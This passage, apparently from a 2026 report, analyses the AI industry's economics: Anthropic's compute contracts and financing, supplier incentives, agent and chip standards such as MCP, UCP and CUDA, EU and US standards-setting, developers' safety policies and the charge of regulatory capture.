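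Ordering too little compute is also risky for a developer. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and if demand is higher than it expected, it has to turn customers away or pay short-term prices. It has some slack, because serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude. In a shortage it could keep customers supplied for a while by doing less research, though this would set back its next models somewhat.

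The SpaceX contract is the easiest to leave but also the least secure. Either company can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Once SpaceX is delivering in full, expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all compute in an average month of the third quarter. SpaceX, a competitor, will therefore be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity at three months' notice.

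### OpenAI's contracts and Google's own chips

OpenAI has no public prospectus from which to build a similar table. Its best-known project is Stargate, a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Because Stargate is a joint investment plan, its total is not comparable with the $895.4 billion in contracts that Anthropic holds alone.

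Plans measured in electrical power are no easier to compare. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025) gives Stargate's planned size as 33 gigawatts and reports an industry estimate that one gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips. At that price, Stargate would cost $1.65 trillion, more than three times the headline figure. Either the plans cover different periods, or the larger one is more a goal than a budgeted plan.

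Google has its own chips and data centres, so it doesn't need a rival's permission to train Gemini, and it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on the work that TPUs do. But it still needs advanced packaging and memory from the same few companies as everyone else, and it rents some capacity from SpaceX.

TPUs also give other developers an alternative to Nvidia. In May, IDC (2026) took Anthropic's deal with SpaceX as a sign that Google's and Amazon's chips were not close to displacing Nvidia's in the largest projects. Anthropic's later contracts make that less clear. It has now committed about $282 billion to Google and Broadcom for TPUs, compared with up to $251 billion to the four companies that supply it with Nvidia chips. Anthropic built software that spreads its work across four kinds of chip, but a developer that wrote its programs for Nvidia's chips would find it harder to switch.

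### Why suppliers sell to a competitor

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell compute to Anthropic while offering models of their own. Each has to weigh the profit from those sales against what its own models would gain if Anthropic had less compute. Let M be the supplier's yearly profit from selling compute to the rival. Let L be the revenue that the rival would lose after a refusal, once it had replaced what it could elsewhere. D is the share of that revenue that would move to the supplier's own models, and g is the supplier's profit on each dollar of it. Refusing pays only if

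D × L × g > M

Google's contract with Anthropic is worth at least $16 billion a year on average. Suppose Google makes a profit of $5 billion a year on it. If Google refused to supply, Anthropic might replace most of the capacity and lose $20 billion in revenue. If a quarter of that went to Gemini, at a profit of 50 cents on the dollar, Google would gain

0.25 × $20bn × 0.5 = $2.5bn

Google would lose $5 billion to gain $2.5 billion if it refused to sell chips to Anthropic, so it should keep selling. But if Anthropic couldn't find other chips and lost $60 billion in revenue, Google would gain $7.5 billion and should refuse. A supplier has less reason to shut out a rival that can buy elsewhere, so competition among cloud companies protects developers even from the cloud companies that compete with them.

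Google also owns part of Anthropic. Bloomberg calculated its stake at 6.6% or more before the listing, and the share offer valued Anthropic at up to $1.02 trillion. If a refusal to supply Anthropic cut that value by 10%, Google would lose almost $7 billion on its shares. It would also lose fees from reselling Claude. But a company that owns part of a rival has less reason to compete hard with it, which can hurt customers even if supply continues.

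The case for selling compute is even stronger at SpaceX. Anthropic will pay it $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Even if SpaceX's refusal to sell put Anthropic out of business, Grok would have to win more than half of Anthropic's sales to replace those payments, assuming equal profit margins. Grok's market position makes that very unlikely.

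If the supplier is short of chips itself, renting one to Anthropic also means giving up whatever its own model could have done with it. SpaceX avoids this problem for now. According to WIRED, it told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models and its customers. It also expects to sell more capacity. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. The companies have announced no such contract.

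Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, but by May SpaceX was renting Anthropic a data centre. This fits the view that AI developers are competing for customers. However, Grok was already trailing, so SpaceX had little to lose by renting to Anthropic even if they were in a contest for control of compute and standards.

A supplier can also weaken a rival without cutting it off, by raising prices when a contract ends, delivering late, or keeping the newest chips for itself. The supplier loses less this way than by refusing to supply the rival, and a competition authority has more difficulty detecting it. Long contracts with fixed terms protect a developer from some of this, so the long, fixed terms that add to the risk of Anthropic's commitments also make its supply more secure.

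### The dispute over cloud partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in a 2025 report. Its staff worried that the deals could reduce other developers' access to compute and skilled people, make it harder for the developers in them to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about a competitor.

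Anthropic's prospectus gives these concerns some support. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", and that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms. Those companies' customers also supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, so a supplier that fell out with Anthropic could hurt its sales as well as its computing. For smaller developers, the problem is how much of the available capacity Anthropic itself takes. The chief executive of Modal, which sells computing power, said in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* that Anthropic was "gobbling up" a lot of it.

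In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Barnett (2026) sees the partnerships as an efficient division of labour. Cloud companies have money and data centres, while developers know how to build models. Partnerships make it easier to enter the market because a young company doesn't have to raise the money for data centres itself. Most developers also work with several cloud companies, which makes it hard for any one of them to shut a developer out.

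Barnett thinks regulators rely too heavily on the theory of monopoly leverage, in which a company uses its power in one market to gain power in another. Legal scholars accept this theory only in particular circumstances. Barnett adds that leading technology companies often lose their position suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared, and that authorities should not act against harm that has not yet occurred.

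Anthropic's contracts support the point about multiple partners. The company has at least eight large suppliers and uses chips from four designers, and its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. But Barnett's article describes the industry at the end of 2025, before Anthropic signed most of these contracts. Minimum payments can also tie a developer to a supplier even when the contract is not exclusive.

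Suppose Anthropic owes Google $16 billion a year whether or not it uses the capacity, and another company offers the same amount of compute for $10 billion. Switching would save $6 billion if Anthropic had no contract, but under the contract it would have to pay both suppliers and spend an extra $10 billion. The new supplier can win additional work as Anthropic grows, but it can't win the work already promised to Google at any price above zero. Other suppliers could compete for these partnerships before they were signed, but may be largely shut out until 2033.

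The contracts may not be harmful overall. Google might not have built the capacity without a guaranteed buyer, and Anthropic chose to sign with several suppliers at once. The case for intervention is stronger against terms that make it harder to switch suppliers but don't help pay for new data centres.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has other companies house and run them. This reduces its reliance on cloud companies, but the chips it leases from Broadcom are still Google's design. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports five-year lease payments of $125.2 billion under the plan.

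### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The Indian Express reports that Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and that Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services. CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion* reports that AMD plans to sell Anthropic tens of billions of dollars' worth of servers and invest up to $5 billion in the company.

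Such a deal can make the supplier's sales look stronger than they are. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which uses it to buy chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in revenue and $6 billion in profit. But the revenue is its own money coming back, so in effect it has spent $4 billion making chips and received a stake in the developer in exchange. That stake is a good investment if the developer succeeds, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker must write it off, which erases the profit it reported.

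Suppliers can also help a customer borrow. Investors are wary of lending to a young company for 15 or 20 years, or against chips that may lose value quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Broadcom and Google make such loans cheaper by agreeing to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data-centre company, stops paying.

The largest recent example is a $63 billion deal from October 2026. Banks and the investment company Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes Broadcom's guarantee. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom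 would pay

0.725 × $60bn − $30bn = $13.5bn

The lenders would lose the remaining $16.5 billion. Broadcom could have to pay at most about $43 billion. A similar earlier arrangement carries about $35 billion in debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic can also borrow from Broadcom to cover some lease payments, by giving it up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets.

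Nvidia has similar interests, since more data centres mean more demand for its chips. It has invested in Lambda, one of Anthropic's suppliers, and reportedly holds the lease on the Texas data centre that Lambda will use for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*. An analyst quoted by UA.News thinks Broadcom has to offer guarantees because Nvidia supports some of its own large customers. On this view, chipmakers compete by offering financial backing as well as through their products, as carmakers do when they offer cheap loans.

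Circular financing has so far mattered less to Anthropic's current spending than to its $895.4 billion in future commitments. In the first nine months of 2026, customers' payments more than covered its computing bill. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, notes that most of its capacity sits on other companies' balance sheets. Those companies can borrow to build data centres largely because Anthropic has promised to pay.

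Anthropic's November share listing raised about $81 billion, which gives it more freedom to choose suppliers that don't offer finance. But its existing arrangements still spread the risk of a default well beyond its shareholders. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose a major customer, owe money on its guarantees and hold notes from a company that couldn't pay. The leased chips might also be hard to rent to other companies, since fewer use TPUs than Nvidia's processors.

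## Technical standards and interfaces

A technical standard is a set of rules that lets separately made products work together, or that lets a buyer or regulator check what a product does. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example from Google's engineers in which linking each of fifty shopping assistants separately to each of fifty retailers takes 2,500 connections. With a common format, each company adapts its software once, for a total of 100 adaptations. Compatibility also affects competition in chips, where Google's are harder to rent out than Nvidia's partly because programmers have written so much AI software for Nvidia's.

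Standards in AI arise in three ways. Software interfaces, such as the format for sending requests to a model, become standards when enough companies adopt them. Committees at recognised bodies write formal standards, which governments can give legal effect. A programming platform owned by one chip maker, such as Nvidia's CUDA, becomes a standard because so many programs depend on it.

### Why a better standard can lose

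The value of a standard to a user depends partly on how many others use it:

V = q + b × n − s

Here q is the standard's quality, n the number of other users, b the benefit each of them brings, and s the cost of switching, which is zero for a standard the user already uses. Economists call b × n a network effect.

Suppose 101 companies use an old protocol whose quality is worth $10,000 to each of them, and every other user adds $100. Each company gets $20,000 of value. A new protocol has a quality worth $14,000 and costs $3,000 to switch to. A company that switches alone gets

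$14,000 + $0 − $3,000 = $11,000

so it keeps the old protocol. If all 101 companies switched, each would get $21,000, which is $1,000 more than it gets now. But switching pays for a single company only after more than 45 others have done it, so the better protocol may never get started.

Translation software can remove this obstacle. If a cheap program converts messages between the two protocols, a company stays connected to all 100 others whichever it uses. Switching is then worth $21,000 to a company even if no others switch, so companies adopt the better protocol. The owner of a standard therefore has little power over users if other companies can translate it cheaply.

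### Why a company gives its standard away

Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year in fees from a protocol it owns. It also has 20% of a $5 billion market for models and makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, so its total profit is $310 million. If it gives the protocol away, more businesses build agents and the market grows to $8 billion. Even if the developer's share slips to 18%, its profit rises to

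0.18 × $8bn × 0.3 = $432m

The developer gains as long as its share stays above 13%. Its rivals gain more, because their combined sales rise from $4 billion to almost $6.6 billion. A company that wants profit can accept that, but one that cares mainly about finishing first might not, since its rivals could spend the extra money on overtaking it.

Standards that are free to use can still entrench their sponsors. The OECD warns that open-source software and common standards can add to a first mover's advantage through network effects and exclusive bundles. The risk depends on who can change the standard and what a company loses if it refuses to use it.

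| Standard | Started by | Who controls changes | What a company loses by refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic, 2024 | Two lead maintainers, with a veto | Ready-made connections to thousands of tools |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, 2025 | A shared project at a foundation | Easy exchange of work with other companies' agents |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, 2025 | OpenAI and Stripe | Sales inside ChatGPT |
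| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and five retail companies, 2026 | A council of ten companies | A checkout button in Google's AI products |
| Open Responses | OpenAI, 2026 | A shared project at a foundation | Little, because other companies translate it |
| CUDA | Nvidia, 2006 | Nvidia | Much of the existing software for AI chips |

### Protocols that connect agents

MCP connects AI applications to tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides access to a resource, such as a company's customer database, and lists what a model may do there. The application passes this list to the model, the model chooses an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

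Monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits rose from 97 million in early 2026 to nearly 500 million by September. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools in August were 98 times their January level, according to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域”*. This increase is more informative because it shows heavy use of Anthropic's protocol in its main rival's product.

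In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over the Agentic AI Foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects. By August 2026 the foundation had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

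The money doesn't buy control of MCP itself. Anthropic said at the time of the donation that the protocol's governance would not change. Under MCP's rules, maintainers take part as individuals and no company has a reserved seat. But two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the leads can propose changes to these rules, and any change needs approval from both the Linux Foundation's project company and two-thirds of the core maintainers. One lead, Den Delimarsky, works at Anthropic, according to an April 2026 post on the MCP blog. The other, David Soria Parra, co-created MCP there.

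Anthropic's people kept much of the formal power over MCP after the donation. They can also create work for other companies. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a major revision that drops the lasting session between an application and a server, so companies that built on sessions have to change their software. MCP's licence limits this power by letting anyone copy the protocol and develop it separately. A company that did this alone would lose the benefits of a widely used standard, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft together could probably take many of MCP's users with them.

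Chinese companies have adopted MCP without becoming dependent on Anthropic. *Ungovernable By Definition* describes agent platforms that OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched within two weeks of one another in September 2026. All three use MCP, but they run on different chips, use different models and serve different markets. The Huawei platform runs on the company's own processors and needs no Western supplier. Anthropic can't cut Huawei off from MCP the way it could cut off a Claude customer.

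Google's A2A protocol lets agents from different companies hand work to one another. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to send it tasks. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, four months after Google's launch. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation a year later. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat in the same way.

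MCP and A2A mostly show companies enlarging a shared market. They make it easier to sell agents and to replace one company's model with another's. Neither Anthropic nor Google can charge for or withhold them.

An open protocol doesn't oblige anyone to open their service. In September 2026 Google let Claude, ChatGPT and other agents control smart-home devices through MCP, which Anthropic had created. *Agents At The Door* reports that Google required users to have a $20-a-month Google subscription and credentials from its cloud service, and forbade agents to unlock doors.

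### Rival protocols for shopping

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, alongside a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. OpenAI's protocol focuses on payment, while Google's covers the whole purchase from product search to delivery.

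To use UCP, a shop lists the features and payment methods it supports in a file at a fixed web address. An agent sends a link to a similar file of its own, and the shop's software selects only the features that both sides support. The agent can then fill a cart and pay, and the shop remains the legal seller.

Google has shared control of UCP with companies that compete with it. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its technical council in April 2026, which filled ten of sixteen possible seats. A seat does not commit a company to open its own shop to outside agents, so Amazon can help shape the standard while keeping its customers to itself. Cognizant's *MCP・ACP・UCP* points out that Amazon still blocks dozens of these agents, including ChatGPT, and has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Stripe backs both UCP and ACP, so it can earn fees whichever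 one succeeds.

A retailer that refuses UCP loses access to some of Google's users. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center UCP Integration Hub* reports that UCP lets retailers put a checkout button on their listings in Gemini and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Control over this access gives Google more influence than the text of the protocol does. Even if another company wrote a better protocol, retailers would still need the one Google chose in order to reach people searching on Google.

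So far that influence has produced little adoption. Rijo put the number of sites that had adopted UCP at 26 in September 2026, though some are very large retailers. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. This is plausible because a shop can support several. For example, if each protocol costs $20,000 to add, and ChatGPT's shoppers would bring in $50,000 in extra profit and Google's $80,000, the shop would profit from adding both. Network effects lead to a single winner only when supporting a second standard costs more than it brings in.

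### Interfaces that copy OpenAI's

Many companies that sell or host models accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, so customers can try another model by changing little more than a web address and a model name. OpenAI's early popularity made its format the obvious one to copy, but the copying also made it easier for customers to leave OpenAI. Willison (2025) counted dozens of slightly incompatible versions of the format and called for a written specification with tests.

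In January 2026, OpenAI published Open Responses, a specification based on its newer Responses interface that sets a common format for requests, answers and the use of tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* notes that OpenAI would benefit if the format were widely adopted, since rivals would have to adapt while its own customers changed nothing. OpenAI gave the specification to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026.

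Anthropic and Google have their own request formats, but customers can already reach their models through Open Responses. Jones explains in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers* that Databricks, a data and AI company, accepts requests in the common format and translates them for Claude and Gemini. This translation takes little effort, which makes it easy to choose between standards, but it doesn't preserve every feature. For example, Databricks doesn't support a field that refers back to an earlier answer, according to *OpenAI가 AAIF에 기증한 Open Responses* (2026).

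OpenAI's advantage here is small. A rival can adopt the format with some programming, or refuse it and leave the work to Databricks. The specification lets any company add features, so OpenAI could gain more by adding ones that work best with its own models. But software that doesn't recognise an added feature can ignore it and still use the rest, so customers would have to choose to depend on the added feature.

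### CUDA and its challengers

Nvidia launched CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could use its graphics processors for general calculations. CUDA includes a programming language, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and large libraries of fast routines. It is free to use, but it is made for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's licence restricts translating compiled CUDA programs to run on other companies' chips.

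Nvidia has good reason to keep CUDA closed. The developer in the example above gave its protocol away and gained because the market grew. Nvidia already sells most AI accelerators, so opening CUDA would add few customers and make it easier for current customers to buy from AMD. The OECD lists existing software ecosystems among the barriers that protect established chip makers.

Competitors have tried to get around CUDA. AMD's ROCm software includes a language so similar to CUDA that programmers can convert much of their code automatically. Google built its own compiler and programming tools for TPUs. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free framework that originated at Meta and works with several kinds of chip. Specialists can write fast routines in OpenAI's Triton language without using CUDA directly. Even with these tools, engineers who switch chips still have to tune and test large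 systems on the new hardware.

The cost of switching to a different kind of chip matters less to larger buyers. Suppose it costs $50 million to move a company's software to chips that are 20% cheaper. A company that spends $100 million a year on chips saves $20 million a year and recovers the cost in two and a half years. One that spends $10 billion saves $2 billion a year and recovers it in about nine days. This helps explain why Anthropic spreads its work across several kinds of chip while smaller developers stay with Nvidia.

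Nvidia's CUDA is the clearest example of control through a software standard, but its hold has weakened among the customers that spend the most. AI models already help OpenAI rewrite its own software, and if they become good at moving programs between chips, smaller companies will also find it cheaper to leave CUDA. For now, CUDA helps Nvidia sell more chips at higher prices, which is enough to explain why Nvidia would want that control.

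### How Europe writes its standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide AI for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, according to the European Ombudsman. Their joint committee drafts each standard, and national standards organisations comment and vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to list the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

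Once the Commission lists a standard, regulators presume that any company following it meets the matching part of the law. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it does. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the first such listing under the AI Act. The standard, EN 18286, describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider uses to design, test and monitor its AI.

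The listing came in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. The EU has meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the delay gives the standards time to appear.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 of the committee's members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% universities and 9% civil society. Taking part requires time and money, which large companies can spare more easily. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group complained to the Ombudsman that the standards bodies don't have to publish members' names or meeting minutes.

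The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that transparency was already part of the standards bodies' code of conduct (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). But on 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more transparency in the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

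One company doesn't necessarily control the result when corporate members hold a majority, because a chip maker, a bank that uses AI and a consultancy that sells compliance advice want different things. The secrecy is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't tell who asked for a particular clause without the participants' names and the minutes.

A single clause in a standard can favour one way of building or selling AI. If a standard required providers to withdraw a faulty model from every user within a day, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply easily, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't, because customers have their own copies. A limit on how often a system makes harmful errors would leave both kinds of developer free to choose how to meet it. EN 18286 concerns procedures and does not prescribe a type of model, so it favours companies that already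 keep thorough records more than it favours any technology. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, which may not include a frontier developer that sells only a general model.

### American evaluation standards

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risks. Its staff draft the guidance and revise it after inviting public comments. Companies can influence the text by commenting, but they don't vote on it as national delegations do in Europe. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests advanced models, usually by agreement with the developer.

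The choice of tests can favour one country's models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, it measured security, performance and how often the answers repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. American models had an obvious advantage on the last test, though a government buyer may have good reason to care about it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to write standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three companies were discussing a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. People familiar with the plan doubted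 that CAISI had the skills and money to test the most advanced models, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*.

The companies are modeling the planned AI body on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews its rules, and the AI body would have no such supervisor.

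It would also start by turning the three companies' existing safety commitments into testable requirements. That is sensible because these companies have experience with the most capable models. But those requirements would also suit their own methods, and a company such as Meta or SpaceX might have to change more to comply. How much this matters depends on whether customers, insurers or governments demand compliance, since until then a rival could refuse without losing much.

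### Exporting a full set of American AI technology

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can support the ones it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

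This is a standards policy as well as a sales policy, because a subsidy to early buyers can change what later buyers choose. In the example of the 101 companies, the first one to switch would need $9,000 to cover its loss, and each company that switches reduces the next one's loss by $200. A sponsor that paid them one at a time would spend $207,000 on the first 46, and the other 55 would then switch without payment. The sponsor comes out ahead only if it earns more than $207,000 from everyone's use of the new protocol, or values their use of it for some other reason.

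The stated aims of Trump's order were to have other countries adopt American AI technology, standards and forms of governance, and to keep the United States dominant in the field. These aims are closer to a contest for position. The subsidies alone would fit an ordinary market, since governments also lend money to buyers of their aircraft without any talk of dominance.

The packages would tie buyers to American chips more than to American models. A foreign ministry that built its agents with MCP could replace an American model with a Chinese one fairly cheaply, and Huawei already supports the protocol. Replacing the chips would cost much more if the ministry's engineers had written their own software in CUDA. The United States would therefore get more lasting influence from exporting chips than from exporting models, and much of the benefit would go to Nvidia.

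## Safety policies, company control and regulation as competitive tools

Governments help AI developers sell abroad and can also restrict what they do at home. Developers already set some limits for themselves, and several now want laws that would also bind their rivals. Such rules can protect the public, a company's market position, or both.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

A frontier developer's safety policy lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will put in place before it builds or releases a model with those capabilities. Safeguards take time and money, so a rival that skips them may pull ahead.

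Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change adds little to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gives the company more discretion. Its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", so Google could decline to adopt them just because other companies had made no similar promise, even if no rival had released a high-risk system.

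In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, though a later footnote allowed weaker ones if a rival had already created the same danger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would "set the pace". It now plans to delay development if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

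Exceptions like these can discourage a rival from dropping safeguards, much as a shop's promise to match prices can discourage discounts. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year with safeguards. If one drops them alone, it earns $13 billion, but if both drop them, each earns $9 billion. A developer that expects its rival to follow therefore expects to earn $1 billion less if it drops them first. But outsiders can't easily check a company's safeguards, so a developer that wrongly believes its rival has dropped them could drop its own, and the rival could then follow.

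Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the February change in Time magazine, saying that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that danger could now grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

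On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and people who want AI to advance faster.

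Anthropic has since delayed its next frontier model, though no promise required it to. It moved the start of training from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. Critics called the delay a missed deadline presented as restraint. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus and gave protection against theft as the reason, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Because the company can end a voluntary delay at any time, this one is weaker evidence of restraint than a binding promise would be.

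### Who could decide to give up profit

A company can put safety before profit only if the people who control it agree and it can pay its bills in the meantime.

| Company | Who has control | What pays for AI if it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most of the board; the founders hold 50.1% of other votes | Investors and lenders |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Investors and lenders |
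| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Advertising |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with a majority of the votes | Its other businesses and investors |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Advertising |

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's founders get their votes from special shares that pay no dividends, though the founders also own ordinary shares. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, against shareholders' returns. This legally protects directors if they forgo profit but doesn't require them to do so. Fortune reports that the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, and that Anthropic can amend the trust's powers.

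OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of its shares after the reorganisation. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. That duty is stricter than Anthropic's, but the foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so a costly safety decision would leave the foundation with less to give away.

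Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet have no comparable public purpose in their structure. Their founders can accept lower profits without being outvoted, but they could use that freedom to spend more on the AI race as easily as on safety. Google's AI work is part of a much larger company, so even heavy losses on Gemini wouldn't force Alphabet to raise new funding.

Anthropic is legally free to forgo profit, but its finances limit how far it can do so. Its obligations for the year after September 2026, mostly for compute, slightly exceed its annualised third-quarter revenue. The money from its share listing could cover a delay of weeks or months. A pause of several years would be very hard to finance, even if the trust wanted one.

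### How the same bill can hurt one company more

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, a strategy that Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983.

If a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year for tests, reports and auditors, a company with $60 billion in annual sales would spend 0.017% of its sales on compliance. A company with $50 million in sales would spend 20%, which is more than most companies earn in profit, so it might have to leave the market.

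The larger company gains from such exits only if

n × R × s × m > F

Here n is the number of rivals that leave, R is each one's sales, s is the share of those sales that the larger company wins, m is its profit on each dollar of them, and F is its own compliance bill. If the company wins 40% of a rival's $50 million in sales and keeps half as profit, it gains $10 million from each exit. One exit just covers the compliance bill, and ten leave a net gain of $90 million, or 0.15% of the company's sales.

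A frontier developer has little to gain from driving out small firms and would gain much more by weakening the fast followers that keep its prices down. If it could charge 5% more in their absence without losing customers, it would earn another $3 billion a year. A rule that burdens cheap open-weight models therefore deserves more suspicion than one that burdens a start-up selling software to dentists.

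### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs President Trump's science council, has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025. That month, he said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

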